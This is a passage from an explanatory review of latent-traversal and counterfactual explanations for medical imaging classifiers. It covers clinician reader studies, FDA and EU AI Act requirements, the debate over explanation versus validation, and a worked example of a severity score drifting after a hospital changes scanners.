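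Confidence in correct predictions rose a little (p = 0.01). Confidence in wrong predictions rose by 0.04, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The spread of the ratings suggests that the true change for wrong predictions could be anywhere from −0.09 to +0.17, if all 240 ratings of them are treated as independent. The animations may therefore have raised confidence in wrong predictions as much as in correct ones. Cohen and colleagues say the result raises concerns about overconfidence, though they add that some of the labels may have been wrong.

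Masses showed the desired pattern because the radiologist could see one kind of mistake the classifier made. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, for a mass, and the animation showed the port shrinking. But each figure for a single finding is based on only 40 ratings, so shifts of this size could be chance.

Both radiologists preferred the animations, which they found more intuitive. One became convinced that the classifier sometimes predicted a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, only because the X-ray showed the chest tube used to treat one. The other noticed cases where the classifier correctly predicted a mass but the explanation missed some large masses. The autoencoder may be partly responsible, because reconstructing an X-ray of a patient with the disease lowered the classifier's score by an average of 0.12 before any edit.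 Some of what the classifier responded to was therefore already missing when the animation began.

The study compared animations with heat maps, but not with giving no explanation. It also asked the radiologists whether they believed the classifier, not what they would have diagnosed, so it cannot show whether the animations would reduce mistakes.

### Accuracy and time

Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured diagnostic accuracy in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*. They recruited 26 medical students and 16 doctors online and used a hierarchical VAE with a causal graph to edit X-rays between healthy, pneumonia and effusion. Participants moved a slider between two possible diagnoses, and accuracy was measured by how close the slider was to the correct end, so leaving it in the middle would score 50%.

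Average accuracy was 61.9% on the first 18 X-rays. Participants then learned that the next 18 would include generated images, and their average accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points, which was not significant. They were less accurate and less confident on generated images than on real ones. On the easiest distinction, between healthy lungs and an effusion, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 69.2% once the set included generated images. The edits may have shown the disease less clearly than real X-rays do, or incorrectly.

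In another task, participants saw a patient's real X-ray and chose which of two edited versions showed a named condition. They scored 67.0%, higher than in the first task, but comparing two images is a different exercise from diagnosing one. The study can't show whether people learn anything from edited images, because it had no group that practised with ordinary X-rays and no final test on new X-rays.

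The study also found practically no correlation (−0.03) between participants' confidence and their accuracy on the first 18 X-rays, which is a reason for caution in judging explanations by how confident doctors feel.

The evidence about reading time comes from a language model that drafts reports on CT scans, described in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026). Readers reported an average of 26.25 minutes per scan without it and 13.13 minutes with it. However, they could copy and edit its draft, whereas a latent traversal provides no draft and gives the reader one more thing to look at, which could well take longer. The paper adds that diagnostic accuracy and clinical safety need separate evaluation. Its readers mostly agreed that the model's statements were correct, but rated their agreement that it had found something they had missed at only 2.6 out of 5.

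Some papers on new methods report no test with clinicians. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, for example, proposes editing images without a generator. The researchers chose test images to match an intended clinical use, in which a clinician wants to know why a classifier called a scan healthy, but they did not test whether the edited images would help that clinician.

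## Clinical use and regulation

Records of clinical use could show whether latent factors and counterfactual images help or harm patients, but recent reviews of authorised devices and of embryo selection do not identify any product or routine service that relies on either.

### Looking for a device in use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices authorized for sale in the United States. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 entries with decisions up to June 2026, 76% of them in radiology. Each entry gives the date of the decision, the submission number, the device's name, the company, the review panel and a product code. None of these describes how a model works internally, so the list can't show whether a device uses a generative model.

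The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page links its entries to public summaries but warns that these leave out most of the information an application may contain. The list is also incomplete, because the FDA finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in such summaries.

*How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found over 100 devices that use AI to generate data. Most of the others analyse data, as do 85.6% of the 736 distinct devices according to *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. A device can generate data without controlling a latent space. Alshahrani lists image reconstruction and noise reduction in scanners among the authorised uses, and these probably account for many of the devices that generate data.

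Embryo selection seemed a likelier place to find latent factors in use, because it involves classifiers like those that DISCOVER explains. Kritsotaki and colleagues reviewed the medical literature up to the end of 2025, with "latent space", "disentangled" and "counterfactual" among their search terms. They judge explanations of this kind less ready for routine use than other approaches, and write that the clinical role of these explanations depends on prospective validation. Their review is the most direct evidence available, but it can't rule out a commercial product that uses latent factors. Fertility companies often train proprietary systems on private data, and Kritsotaki and colleagues note that outsiders find these systems difficult to audit.

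The lack of reported harm is not evidence of safety, because there is no known group of patients in whom anyone could have recorded harm. Authorisation alone would not supply that evidence. About 96% of the entries on the FDA's list went through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only three of 1,059 cleared radiology devices had registered prospective trials, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

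### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Much diagnostic software needs such an assessment.

The European Commission's current text of *Article 13* requires companies to design such systems so that the organisations using them, such as hospitals, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also give results for particular groups of patients and specifications for the input data. Companies must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

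Article 14 of the Commission's text, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly with the tools available, and overrule or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed their start by a year, to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then will fall under the rules only if its maker significantly changes its design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

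The Commission had proposed taking medical devices largely out of the Act's scope, but the Council and Parliament decided against this in May 2026, the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports in *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. The details could still change, because the amended Act lets the Commission limit specific duties where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and that law is under revision. The Council of the EU expects Parliament to vote on its position in early 2027.

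Device law already requires makers to show, through clinical evaluation, that their software is safe and gives accurate, clinically relevant results. In joint guidance, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board and its Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) interpret device law together with the AI Act. They describe explainability as a binding obligation for high-risk devices and expect makers to provide interpretation tools. This goes further than the wording of Article 13 of the AI Act, which prescribes no method of explanation.

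Patients gain less from the Act than hospitals do. *Article 86*, in the Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for systems listed in Annex III. Diagnostic imaging devices are normally classed as high-risk through Annex I, so this right would not cover them.

### American and British guidance

The FDA and the British regulator, the MHRA, have set out their expectations for transparency mainly in guidance. With Health Canada, they issued principles of good machine learning practice in 2021 and principles on transparency in 2024. Under the transparency principles, developers should tell users about a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available.

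Alshahrani lists two further FDA guidance documents. One, which is final and was updated in August 2025, covers predetermined change control plans, in which a company specifies future changes to its software and how it will test them. The other, issued in January 2025 and still a draft, covers managing AI devices throughout their lives.

The FDA calls a device "GenAI-enabled" if generative models are integral to its output or functionality. A program that graded fractures and showed edited images would probably qualify. The FDA would then base its oversight on the risks of the program's intended use and technology.

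### Whether a latent traversal would meet these duties

None of these texts requires latent factors or edited images. A traversal could count as an interpretation tool under Article 14 only if it led clinicians to interpret the output correctly. In the fracture series by Keicher and colleagues, the wrong vertebra collapsed, which could have misled a user about what the grade meant.

Accuracy figures, results for groups of patients and input specifications have to come from tests on patients' scans, so a traversal can't supply them. A traversal might also increase automation bias, since the latent traversals in the *Gifsplanation* reader study did not lower radiologists' confidence in wrong predictions. A company that built a traversal into its device would have to test the traversal like any other component and explain where it fails.

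### Explanation or validation

Regulators ask for both explanation and evidence of accuracy, but researchers disagree about which one doctors should rely on. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations of individual predictions give false reassurance. When a heat map highlights the right part of a scan, doctors tend to assume that the model used the same features they would have used. Explanations also have errors of their own, so they can't confirm that a prediction is correct. Ghassemi and colleagues want doctors to rely on thorough validation, as they do with drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. They see explanations as more useful to developers and auditors.

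Traversals partly address the complaint about heat maps, but the point about errors applies to them at least as strongly because they depend on the decoder.

Cynthia Rudin also distrusts explanations added to a finished model, but draws a different conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can understand directly, and she disputes that these must be less accurate.

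Researchers who build structured latent spaces cite this argument to support their approach. Munroe and colleagues likewise classify disentangled latent spaces as "intrinsic" methods, which make interpretability part of a model's design. This label overstates how interpretable models such as Attri-VAE are. A clinician can follow the step from a labelled number to a diagnosis, but nobody can interpret the deep encoder that produces the number.

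Kritsotaki and colleagues describe a rule-based tool that fits Rudin's argument better. It advises when to trigger ovulation during fertility treatment, using the number of follicles in each size range and the level of the hormone oestradiol. Clinicians can check both inputs and every rule, and in internal validation the tool performed about as well as more complex models.

The same review describes a deep network that meets some of the demands of both sides. It gives continuous scores to the two parts of an early embryo that embryologists already grade. The researchers trained it on 2,760 embryos and applied it to 15,228 with known outcomes. Higher scores were associated with higher live birth rates, and this was also true at a second institution. The network is no easier to interpret than Attri-VAE's encoder, but its scores have a familiar meaning and the researchers compared them with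 an outcome that matters to patients. Developers could test a latent severity score in the same way, whether or not the latent space is disentangled.

Validation studies can also be misleading. In a study of 250 embryo transfers, 81% of embryos implanted when embryologists followed an AI ranking, compared with 68% when they graded manually. But the patients had chosen the method, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study also found no difference in live births.

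Later work mostly supports putting validation first. Kritsotaki and colleagues conclude that explanations help with auditing and communication but don't make up for weak methods. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when they saw predictions from a biased model, and adding heat maps did not significantly reduce this effect. However, even good validation covers only the conditions tested, so its results may not hold after a hospital replaces its equipment.

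### A severity score after a scanner change

Suppose a hospital grades spinal fractures on CT scans with a score measured along a direction in a generative model's latent space. In the training data, most severe fractures came from a centre with unusually sharp images, so the score rises with sharpness as well as severity. The hospital refers patients for treatment if they score 1.5 or more. It then buys a new scanner whose noise-reduction software produces smoother images, and every score falls by 0.3.

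Suppose the scores previously followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The software used to flag about 23 patients in 1,000, and now it flags 5. The other 18 don't get a referral, and the screen shows no sign of a problem.

The company's AUC would not have revealed the problem to the hospital, because lowering every score by the same amount does not change how patients on the new machine rank against each other. Tests on several scanners would have revealed it only if the company had also checked how many fractures the software detected at the fixed threshold of 1.5. Attri-VAE's failure on a different type of MRI was easier to spot, because its AUC fell almost to the level of random guessing.

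The easiest check is to read the input specifications before scanning the first patient. If they list the scanners and image settings that the company tested, staff can see that the new machine is not included. The software could also check this automatically, because CT files normally record the scanner model and settings. A software update to an existing scanner is easier to overlook. Imaging systems make up 399 of the 1,614 authorisations that Alshahrani counted, and users may be less aware of the AI in such equipment than of a separate program.

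If the hospital goes ahead, it can compare scores for patients who have had recent scans on both machines. If the differences typically vary by 0.3 from one patient to the next, 20 patients would give an average difference accurate to within about 0.13, which is enough to detect the fall. Scanning a plastic test object would show that sharpness had changed, but not how this affects the score.

Once the scanner is in use, the hospital can detect a change fastest by tracking the average score. The average across 100 patients typically varies by about 0.05 by chance, so a fall of 0.3 would be easy to detect. Counting referrals is slower. With 200 scans a month, the hospital would expect four or five referrals a month before the change and one afterwards, but about one month in 18 would have one or none even without a change.

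The average grade can fall because the software is missing fractures or because the patients are healthier. To find out which, radiologists can measure vertebral height loss in a random sample of patients and compare it with the software's grades. If the patients are healthier, the measured height loss will also be lower. The sample needs to include patients the software did not flag, because any missed fractures would be among them.

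A latent traversal would probably not reveal the problem at this stage, because it would still show a convincing vertebral collapse even when starting from a score that is 0.3 too low. It could have helped during development if someone had measured the sharpness of the decoded images and noticed that sharpness rose with the fracture grade.

According to the MDCG guidance, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, which could help staff who find the fault identify everyone scored since the scanner change. Adding 0.3 to each score would correct the grades only if every patient's score had fallen by the same amount. CT images of larger patients contain more noise, so noise reduction may alter their scores more. In the United States, the company could include this recalibration in a predetermined change control plan, and it should then test the corrected score separately in patients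 of different sizes.
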